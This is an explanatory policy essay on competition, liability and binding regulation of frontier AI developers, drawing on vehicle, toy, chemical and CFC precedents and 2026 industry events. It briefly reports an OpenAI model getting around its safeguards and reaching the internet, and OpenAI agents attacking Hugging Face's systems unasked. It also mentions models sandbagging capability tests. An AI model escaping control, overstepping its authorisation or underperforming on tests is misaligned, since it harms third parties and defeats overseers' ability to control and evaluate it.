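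Critics dispute how much the company gave up. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that, from the old policy's second version, a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. They still think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they accept that the collective action problem is real and prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could trigger an expensive pause.

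The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. An Anthropic executive explained the change to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

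A company that simply wanted to release models sooner could give the same explanation, so it is weak evidence of motive. It is better evidence about voluntary commitments, because Anthropic, whose founders had made safety its purpose, still would not bind itself in advance to a pause that its rivals might ignore.

### The delays of autumn 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training of the next generation of models would start at least six weeks late, in January, so that the company could improve its security and the models' alignment. No incident had forced the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than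 100 people to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

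These delays rule out the crudest version of premise 4, that competition prevents a firm from paying for any safety measure its rivals skip. One explanation is that the companies now estimate L to be so high that caution is worth the expense. OpenAI had just seen a safeguard fail, and a serious accident could hurt either company more than losing a few weeks' lead would.

But the delays also show how far a firm will go alone. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It calls the shorter wait an experiment, so caution about a new procedure may explain part of the difference. The rest is roughly what premise 4 would predict, since it holds that a firm takes some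 precautions alone and would take several times as many if its rivals had to take them too.

The leading companies could in principle agree to slow down. In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development should slow, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that their proposals depended on mutual action and, to some extent, on regulation. Each company would also need to check that the others were keeping the agreement, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of a company's own precautions, but it is less clearly true of a joint limit on how fast companies develop new models.

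### Customers, courts and insurers

A firm might not need a mandate if the market rewarded its caution. Suppose that customers in the two-firm example move business worth r from a firm that skips testing to one that tests. The firm that skips then takes only 4 − r from its rival, and testing becomes the better choice once r exceeds 6 − L, the same amount as the penalty. If L is 3, r must exceed 3, which is three quarters of the 4 that the firm would otherwise take by skipping.

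Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes such rewards as a "Race to the Top". Many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Other companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but some evidence supports it. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have published safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first. Publishing a framework requires little of a company, however, so the spread of frameworks is weak evidence that rivals would copy a six-week delay.

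Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors seemed to approve of that delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan mentions rumours over the preceding weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's price is not enough to tell whether investors were rewarding caution or reacting to signs of a more powerful model.

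Customers are most likely to pay for safety that protects them. A bank will pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from making a pathogen, and its staff may be annoyed when the filter refuses a legitimate question. Carmakers had the same difficulty selling automatic braking that protects pedestrians.

Liability could make a firm take account of outsiders, since the expected damages would work like a penalty if a court made a careless developer pay for all the harm it caused. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose skipping the tests creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident that costs outsiders 2,000, an expected loss of 20. A firm worth 100 can lose at most 100 in court, so its expected liability is only 1. With L at 3, that is well short of the extra 3 needed to make testing worthwhile.

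Insurance would close this gap if the firm had to buy cover for the full 2,000. An insurer would charge a careless firm about 20 a year more than a careful one, so the careless firm would start testing. But insurers limit how much they will cover. In the 1950s, American insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only about $60 million, so in 1957 Congress promised public money for larger accidents and capped the industry's liability. A firm whose own losses are limited also has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, so the government would have to require it. And an insurer could charge careful developers less only if it could tell them from careless ones, which takes the same tests that a regulator would need.

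## Rivals the rule may not reach

A common rule protects a careful firm only from competitors that the rule also binds. Premise 5 is that the rule binds every competitor that matters. Car law comes close to meeting this premise, because a foreign car has to cross the border before anyone in the country can buy it.

### How product rules reach foreign firms

The 1966 vehicle Act made it illegal to import a new car that does not meet the federal standards. A foreign maker must also name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. A Japanese company that left out the collapsible steering column would save money on each car but could not sell it to Americans. In a third country without such a rule, the company could still undercut rivals that installed the column.

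Carmakers that sell in many countries dislike meeting different rules in each, and governments have made two agreements through the United Nations to help them. Under the 1958 agreement, countries adopt common regulations on parts such as brakes and headlamps, and each must accept approvals issued by other countries that apply the same regulation. A headlamp approved in Germany can be sold in Japan without a second test. Neither the United States nor China has joined. American carmakers certify their own cars, so the US government has no approvals to exchange.

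Both countries belong to the 1998 agreement, which has weaker requirements. Its members write global regulations, and a government that votes for one promises to start its own adoption process but may still decide against adopting it. In 2008 the members agreed on a regulation to make car fronts less harmful to pedestrians' heads. NHTSA did not propose an American version until September 2024.

Trade law pushes in the same direction. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers requires governments to base their technical regulations on international standards, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as health or national security. In 2002 Peru used this clause to defeat a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed the name for others. An ISO standard on frontier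 models would therefore carry some weight in national law, although a country could probably justify a stricter test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But the agreement may not apply at all, because it covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service.

A large market can also spread its rules without any treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company follows the strictest large market's rule everywhere if making two versions would cost more. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the EU's data protection law, which led organisations worldwide to change how they handle personal data. For AI, the effect depends on what the rule covers. A developer trains a model once for all its customers, so a European rule about training would change the model that Brazilians use.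 A rule requiring a filter on the model's answers need not spread, because the developer can run the filter only in Europe.

Car law mostly attaches to a sale or an import. An AI rule could attach at several points.

| The rule attaches to | Who must comply | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to customers in the country | Every developer that serves them, domestic or foreign | Firms that keep their models to themselves |
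| Publication of weights | Developers in the country | Foreign publishers, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Hosting | Companies in the country that run models for others | People who run a copy on their own computers or use a foreign host |
| Training | Firms that train large models in the country | Foreign firms, and models below the threshold |
| Chips | Buyers who depend on a controlled supply | Buyers with smuggled or home-made chips |

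### Foreign developers and China's own rules

A rule on sales applies to foreign developers in principle, but their products don't pass through a port where they could be stopped. A Chinese company can answer an American's questions from a computer in Singapore. The regulator could fine the company's local subsidiary, or order app stores, payment firms and cloud providers to drop its product. Customers would then lose a cheap option. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes part of the Chinese models' success abroad to their lower prices.

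On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the final rules keep that exception, foreign governments can still set conditions for the access that Chinese developers sell.

Those developers also have compulsory rules at home. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that Chinese national standards numbered "GB" are usually mandatory and those numbered "GB/T" are recommended. One mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, requires online services to label AI-generated content. According to Inside Privacy (2025), it took effect on 1 September 2025 and calls for both explicit and implicit labels.

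The main standard on the safety of chatbots and similar services is only recommended. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) nevertheless has practical force, because it supports the filing process that services able to influence public opinion must go through. Some of its requirements are numerical:

- A developer must sample a data source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
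- At least 90 per cent of the model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks.
- The service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others.

An inspector could check these requirements more easily than most of those in the European code of practice. But the risks they cover mostly concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and the infringement of people's rights. A 90 per cent pass rate would also be far too lax in tests for help with a biological weapon. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek companies helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

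In August, a vice minister put the number of key Chinese AI standards at nearly 200, according to People's Daily Online's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). It is hard to tell from that total how far the standards address frontier dangers. Chinese regulators are aware of these dangers, and the committee behind the chatbot standard added loss of control to its list of risks in September 2025, China Briefing notes. But the list is part of a framework, which is not binding. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, they will probably do little about a danger until Beijing requires them to act, and then do a good deal.

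### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a composite index. On 3 December, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

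The figure depends on the date and the tests used. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that public benchmarks make open models look better than they are. By any of these estimates, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model could be available to download within a year.

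A rule could apply when a developer publishes a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. Because users can strip out the safeguards, the test would have to cover the model without them. That test would be much harder to pass, and for some abilities it would amount to a ban on open release. Much of the burden would fall on researchers and small companies that study or adapt open models. The rule would not bind Moonshot. Chinese officials have so far let companies publish their best models, and Tech Policy Press infers that they did not consider the risk unacceptable. Openness also puts Chinese technology into use around the world. The Jamestown Foundation thinks Beijing may introduce a "tiered governance" framework for these models, which could bring some restrictions.

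Hosting is a more promising place to regulate, because large models need large computers. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. That is far more than a personal computer has, so most people will use such a model through a company that runs it for them. Even Moonshot ran short of capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, while planning a release that would let other organisations host the model. A law could require those hosts to run the same filters and keep the same records as the original developer. Hosts would have to test a model they did not build, and pass on the expense. The rule would stop casual misusers, but not a criminal group that could rent computers abroad.

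### Models that never leave the company

A prototype car on a private track endangers few people outside the company, but an AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory. It may be connected to other computers, thieves may steal it, and its developer can use it to build a more powerful successor. The OpenAI model that reached the internet in September did so from inside the company. A rule that applies only on sale, as much of the EU's AI Act does, would come too late to prevent these dangers. It would also give a firm a reason to keep its best model private, since the firm could gain the technical lead without passing the test.

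The alternative is to regulate training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests doing so in stages. A company would first notify the government before a very large training run, then submit an assessment of its risks, and eventually need permission, as it would for a rocket launch or certain biological experiments. But nobody has a finished model to test at that point, so the regulator would have to rely on predictions of its abilities. Each week of waiting would also leave very expensive computers idle or doing less valuable work.

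Governments would also need to know that a training run was taking place. Belfield describes reports from large data centres and a technical check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips at random. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects commercial secrets but means that chips answering customers' questions would look as busy as chips running a model on secret research. Policing internal use would require the company's own logs and a duty to test the finished model before staff use it for research.

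### Developers below the threshold

Computation thresholds exempt small developers because a full safety case would cost them a large share of their income. American car law similarly lets a maker of replica classic cars sell up to 325 a year without meeting the standards for whole vehicles. That exemption is tolerable because 325 cars can cause only a limited number of crashes. But the harm from an AI model need not depend on its developer's sales, since a single user could start an epidemic with it.

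Better methods also reduce the computation needed for any given ability. If the requirement fell each year to a sixth of the previous year's level, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the House bill, would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two. By then it would also be below Anthropic's proposed threshold, and a company with little revenue could perhaps afford to train it.

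Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a few of the largest systems. That makes sense if the aim is to watch the frontier, where unknown abilities are most likely to appear, but the threshold should fall if the aim is to control an ability already known to be dangerous. Belfield assumed that computation would continue to drive progress, and conceded that the scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly.

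A threshold based on ability would avoid this problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed figure for computation. But a developer learns its model's abilities only by testing it, so every developer with a plausible candidate would have to run at least some tests. A cheap screening test, with the full requirements only for models that fail it, would keep the burden on a university or start-up small. The screening test would also have to be hard for a capable model to pass by accident or by deliberate underperformance, and testers have struggled to make even expensive tests that reliable.

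### Would a binding rule hand the lead to a foreign rival?

The objection is that a country can effectively bind only its own firms. If American companies must wait for tests while Chinese ones release at will, the Chinese companies will take customers first and then the technical lead. The same dangerous models would still be built, but by firms under less supervision. In the earlier two-firm example, with an accident loss of 3, a rule that bound only one firm would leave that firm with 1 instead of the 4 it would earn without any rule.

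The objection leaves out that a partial rule can be good for the public even when it is bad for the firm it binds. In the example, having one firm test instead of none halves the expected loss to outsiders, unless the careless firm's gains let it do more damage.

The usual reply is that the rule controls access to the American market, so a Chinese company cannot win customers there by skipping the tests. This is persuasive for commercial sales, at least of models that businesses use openly. But the rule does not cover customers in third countries, or constrain a government that wants a powerful model for military use and does not care where it may be sold.

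Another reply is that the leader could wait for a while and still be ahead. If the followers did not slow down, a six-week wait would shorten a 93-day lead by nearly half, and a three-month wait would use up almost all of it. These figures are only a rough guide to the contest between countries, because they compare public models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Much of a safety test can also run alongside other work, so a rule that requires testing need not delay a release by a full day for each day of testing. The objection is strongest against long pauses and weakest against duties such as keeping records or securing weights, and securing weights also makes it harder for a rival to steal the leader's model.

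American export controls on chips help to preserve the lead, according to AsiaOne, although Chinese firms are finding workarounds. Belfield proposes using such controls as an incentive, by letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. The plan has some force because few companies can make these chips, but it would weaken as China learned to do without foreign supplies. Asia Society reports that Chinese laboratories have already reorganised around the shortage, which took engineering time, and that some people in the industry think the controls can undermine safety.

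The remaining reply is to negotiate. Each government could accept the other's tests, as members of the 1958 vehicle agreement do, so a developer could test once and sell in both countries. That requires common tests and some trust in whoever runs them. Qiao and colleagues treat mutual recognition of certificates as one sign of a country's readiness to govern frontier AI. They found that the 24 countries they examined were relatively weak at technical evaluation and verifying compliance.

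In September 2026 the two governments did at least set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Beijing has its own reasons to take part. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Chinese officials, but also prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

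Mutual recognition could start with models on sale, because each government can buy access to the other country's models and repeat the tests. A deal on internal models would be much harder to reach, because it would mean letting inspectors from a rival country or an international agency into the laboratories where the next generation is being trained.

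## When firms support rules that bind them

Contrary to Premise 6, firms do not always support a safety rule once it binds their competitors too, as the carmakers' lawsuit over automatic emergency braking shows. Companies do sometimes ask for regulation, but usually for a reason beyond equal treatment, and that reason affects how strict a rule they will accept.

### A rule that costs rivals more

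A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises a competitor's costs by more, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). The competitor sells less, the market price rises, and a firm that can comply cheaply sells more at the higher price. An expensive regulation also works sooner and costs the firm less than trying to ruin the competitor by selling below cost, which loses money until the competitor gives up.

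Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, uses this idea to explain why a growing number of firms lobby for limits on carbon emissions. Such limits shift market share towards firms that can adjust cheaply. The mathematical appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* shows how large the difference must be when two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. If a rule adds c<sub>1</sub> to the cost of each unit that firm 1 makes and c<sub>2</sub> to firm 2's, then

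firm 1's profit = (α + c<sub>2</sub> − 2c<sub>1</sub>)² / 9,

where α measures the size of the market. Firm 1 gains from the rule only if its own added cost is less than half its rival's.

When α is 12, each firm earns 16 without a rule. A rule that adds 2 per unit to both firms' costs cuts each one's profit to about 11, so both have reason to oppose it even though it treats them identically. A rule that adds 1 per unit to firm 1's costs and 4 to firm 2's raises firm 1's profit to about 22 and cuts firm 2's to about 3. Firm 1 has a good reason to lobby for that rule, regardless of its views on the climate.

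But adjustment costs change slowly, and corporate support for climate rules has grown fast, so these costs cannot be the whole explanation. The formula also leaves out any benefit the firms get from preventing the harm.

George Stigler argued more broadly in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, and that it mainly serves them. One of his tests looked at the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking freight from the railways. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries, and where the railways specialised in long journeys on which lorries were little threat.

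The tobacco industry is a clearer case. Philip Morris, which sold about half of America's cigarettes, backed the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. The law restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new products, which hurt smaller brands more than the market leader. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Public health groups also supported it, so a law that favours the largest firm can still be worth having.

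AI rules could favour large developers in a similar way, because much of the cost of testing does not depend on a company's sales. A $20 million safety case takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent at one that earns $100 million. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports small developers' concern that safety frameworks drafted with a handful of dominant firms will entrench closed models. Some developers of open models feared being left out of even a voluntary government review, because customers might prefer the "government-approved" alternatives.

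This theory fits Anthropic's proposals only partly. Anthropic's framework exempts small developers, which a company that wanted to burden start-ups would not do. But Anthropic's main rivals are too large to be exempt, and some publish their models' weights. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a test that a model must pass after users have removed its safeguards would put little burden on Anthropic and could stop a competitor's release.

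### When one firm's accident hurts the others

After the 2007 recalls of toys with lead paint and loose magnets, parents could not easily tell safe toys from dangerous ones, and careful manufacturers suffered along with careless ones. That September, with Christmas approaching, the largest American toymakers asked the federal government to require safety testing. Voluntary testing would have done less to restore confidence, because every manufacturer already claimed to be careful.

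The 2008 toy law let a manufacturer run the compulsory tests in its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that the testers were protected from pressure from the rest of the company. Mattel, which had issued some of the largest recalls, got this permission in 2009. Small workshops that made wooden toys had to pay outside laboratories to test each design, and Congress did not ease their burden until 2011. The large firms wanted to rescue the industry's reputation, but they also ended up with a rule they could meet more cheaply than their smallest competitors could.

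Some in the AI industry have a similar fear. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei argues that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, since similar but less severe ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. A worse accident at any laboratory could expose all of them to public anger, lawsuits and emergency legislation.

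Because firms share a reputation, they have a reason to want a rule that the public trusts, but not necessarily one that works. Outsiders can see that a testing law exists but cannot easily judge the tests. A developer concerned mainly with public confidence might therefore be satisfied with a certificate that METR, or any other demanding reviewer, would consider worthless.

### When the likely alternative is worse

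Firms also support a rule when they expect the alternative to be less convenient. For decades, the American chemical industry was comfortable with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which federal regulators restricted very few chemicals. Then states began to write their own laws, and large retailers drew up lists of ingredients they did not want. The industry's main association came to support a stronger federal law, which Congress passed in 2016 after long bargaining over how far it would override state laws. Carmakers had reached a similar position in 1966.

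PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the leading AI companies disagreed about a safety bill Massachusetts legislators have considered. OpenAI objected to the bill's AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois, where developers would have an outside safety audit every year. It warned that "fragmented oversight" around the country would turn out badly. That is a reasonable objection to having a different audit in every state, but a company that wanted to keep only the least demanding audit would make the same objection.

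A company can sometimes avoid a stricter law by doing a little voluntarily. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between firms and consumers, who must spend time and money organising before they can win a law. Suppose a law would reduce pollution by an amount worth 40 to a factory's neighbours, and campaigning for it would cost them 30. They would gain 10, so they campaign. If the factory first makes a reduction worth 15, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the neighbours don't campaign.

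The neighbours in this example are better off, because they get 15 without having to campaign, instead of a net 10. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone. They also found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. But the neighbours' gain depends on their knowing what the voluntary reduction is worth. If they mistake a reduction worth 2 for one worth 15, they give up the campaign and end up worse off.

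Experiments suggest that modest voluntary measures can weaken the demand for laws. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran separate experiments on voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached through the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which counts against the view that an industry-wide pledge is a step towards a law.

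The evidence is mixed. Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that an announced change in corporate practice can increase public support for making the change compulsory, depending on a person's politics. A company's action may persuade people that the problem is real or the solution affordable. Egorov and Harstad add in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* that the same voluntary step can have different purposes. In their model, a firm that faces no regulator regulates itself only under pressure from a boycott. When there is a regulator, the firm regulates itself to prevent public rules, and activists continue the boycott to bring those rules about.

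These studies concern voluntary programmes, but a weak law can be even more effective than a voluntary programme at preventing a strong law. Once Congress has passed a law, many legislators will consider the subject closed for years. A federal law can also bar states from setting stricter rules, which a company's pledge cannot do.

Sometimes a firm supports a rule simply because it already complies. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while more modest ones that matched the industry's own practice had become law. Such laws are still useful because they stop a company from abandoning a practice when it becomes inconvenient, and they require competitors that never adopted it to do so. But a company's support for them is weak evidence that it would support a rule requiring it to change.

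### DuPont and the end of CFCs

DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known example of a firm that came to support the end of its own product. These gases cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

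The United States banned CFCs from most aerosols in 1978, while most European countries did not. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, then largely stopped after the 1980 election, when further regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and no customer would pay that while CFCs were legal. DuPont also joined other producers and users in funding an alliance to oppose new controls.

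DuPont's position changed in two stages. In September 1986, after British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the alliance and then DuPont accepted an international limit on CFCs. A year later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve consumption by the end of the century. But when three senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise, its chairman replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify a dramatic reduction. Eleven days later, an international panel that NASA organised reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

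Historians disagree about why DuPont supported controls on CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company expected to profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, and a ban would create a market for more expensive substitutes that only a few large chemical companies could develop. Edward Parson gives this explanation much less weight in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), because DuPont had no secret breakthrough in substitutes when it first accepted controls. Others stress the science, or the company's fear of lawsuits and of stricter American rules that would not have applied to its European competitors.

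No new substitute appeared between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the panel published its report, which one of DuPont's own scientists had worked on. The science therefore explains the timing of the second decision better than profit does. It explains the first decision less well, because DuPont had treated the evidence as inconclusive for twelve years. By 1986 DuPont probably faced either a national limit or an international one, and an international limit would also bind producers in Europe and Japan.

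DuPont could afford to change its mind because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue and it expected to profit from selling replacements to the same customers. The causes also affected one another. Without expected regulation there was no market for substitutes, so the company had little reason to develop them, and the lack of substitutes gave it a strong reason to doubt the science.

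AI developers resemble the DuPont of 1980 more than the DuPont of 1988. Frontier models are nearly the entire business of Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company has a safer product that its customers could switch to. They differ from DuPont in that their own leaders describe the danger as real, which favours regulation. The comparison also suggests that when firms resist, a legislature can set a date for a binding rule. If the firms believe the date will hold, it can start the research that later makes the rule acceptable.

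### What AI companies did in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was the first serious test of what rules American AI companies would accept. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training.

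OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the subject belonged to the federal government. Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, above all to stop the state from punishing inadequate precautions before they caused harm. After the legislature made several of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill. In the June essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei still describes "mixed feelings" about the bill. He explains that in the company's own voluntary policies, requirements that turned out to matter little had often taken up most of the effort.

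The following year California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. The earlier bill would have allowed a fine of $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the European code of practice or made a testing agreement with the federal government.

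Anthropic already did most of what SB 53 required, so it had to change little to comply. But when it endorsed the bill, it asked for further requirements, including more detail about developers' tests, and suggested that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations might miss some powerful models. Anthropic also supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The companies and their leaders have spent money on both sides. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in backing. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety law. Meta set up its own funds to support state candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour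 AI safeguards.

Donations are better evidence than essays because the donor spends money and may make enemies, but they don't show which rules the donor wants. Leading the Future also says it favours a national framework for AI, by which it means one that would replace state laws.

### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026 the leading companies all accepted some federal role, but they disagreed about a regulator's powers. OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic published its own. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the main difference is that OpenAI's outside evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's scheme would let the government block or reverse one. The institute adds that OpenAI's plan depends on thresholds and assessors that do not yet exist, and that policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating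 them.

Anthropic's framework is the most detailed request for regulation from any of these companies. Developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator and provide the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company seeks the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Companies that followed the rules could still be sued, which is an unusual concession from a firm seeking regulation.

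In September, Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards.

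Agreement on the principle did not extend to the details. In November, Amodei published five principles for legislation, including a legal speed limit on AI that builds better AI. They got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have been on opposite sides all year over open models and China. Their companies' commercial positions also differ. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, so it gains when more of them train models and loses if a law reduces their number or slows them down. Meta, which had earlier refused to sign the European code, has published the weights of many of its models.

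### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October the news site Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is valuable evidence because a company writes differently for legislators than for the public. It was weaker than the June framework on several points.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators who meet government standards, perhaps with a licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
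| Who pays | The developer, or possibly a common fund | The developer may, if the fee does not depend on the result |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | A federal court only, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws on frontier AI | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Mostly give way to the federal law |
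| Later changes | An agency reviews the coverage every year and may issue rules | The Commerce Department may not set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, under the leaked bill, the government could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

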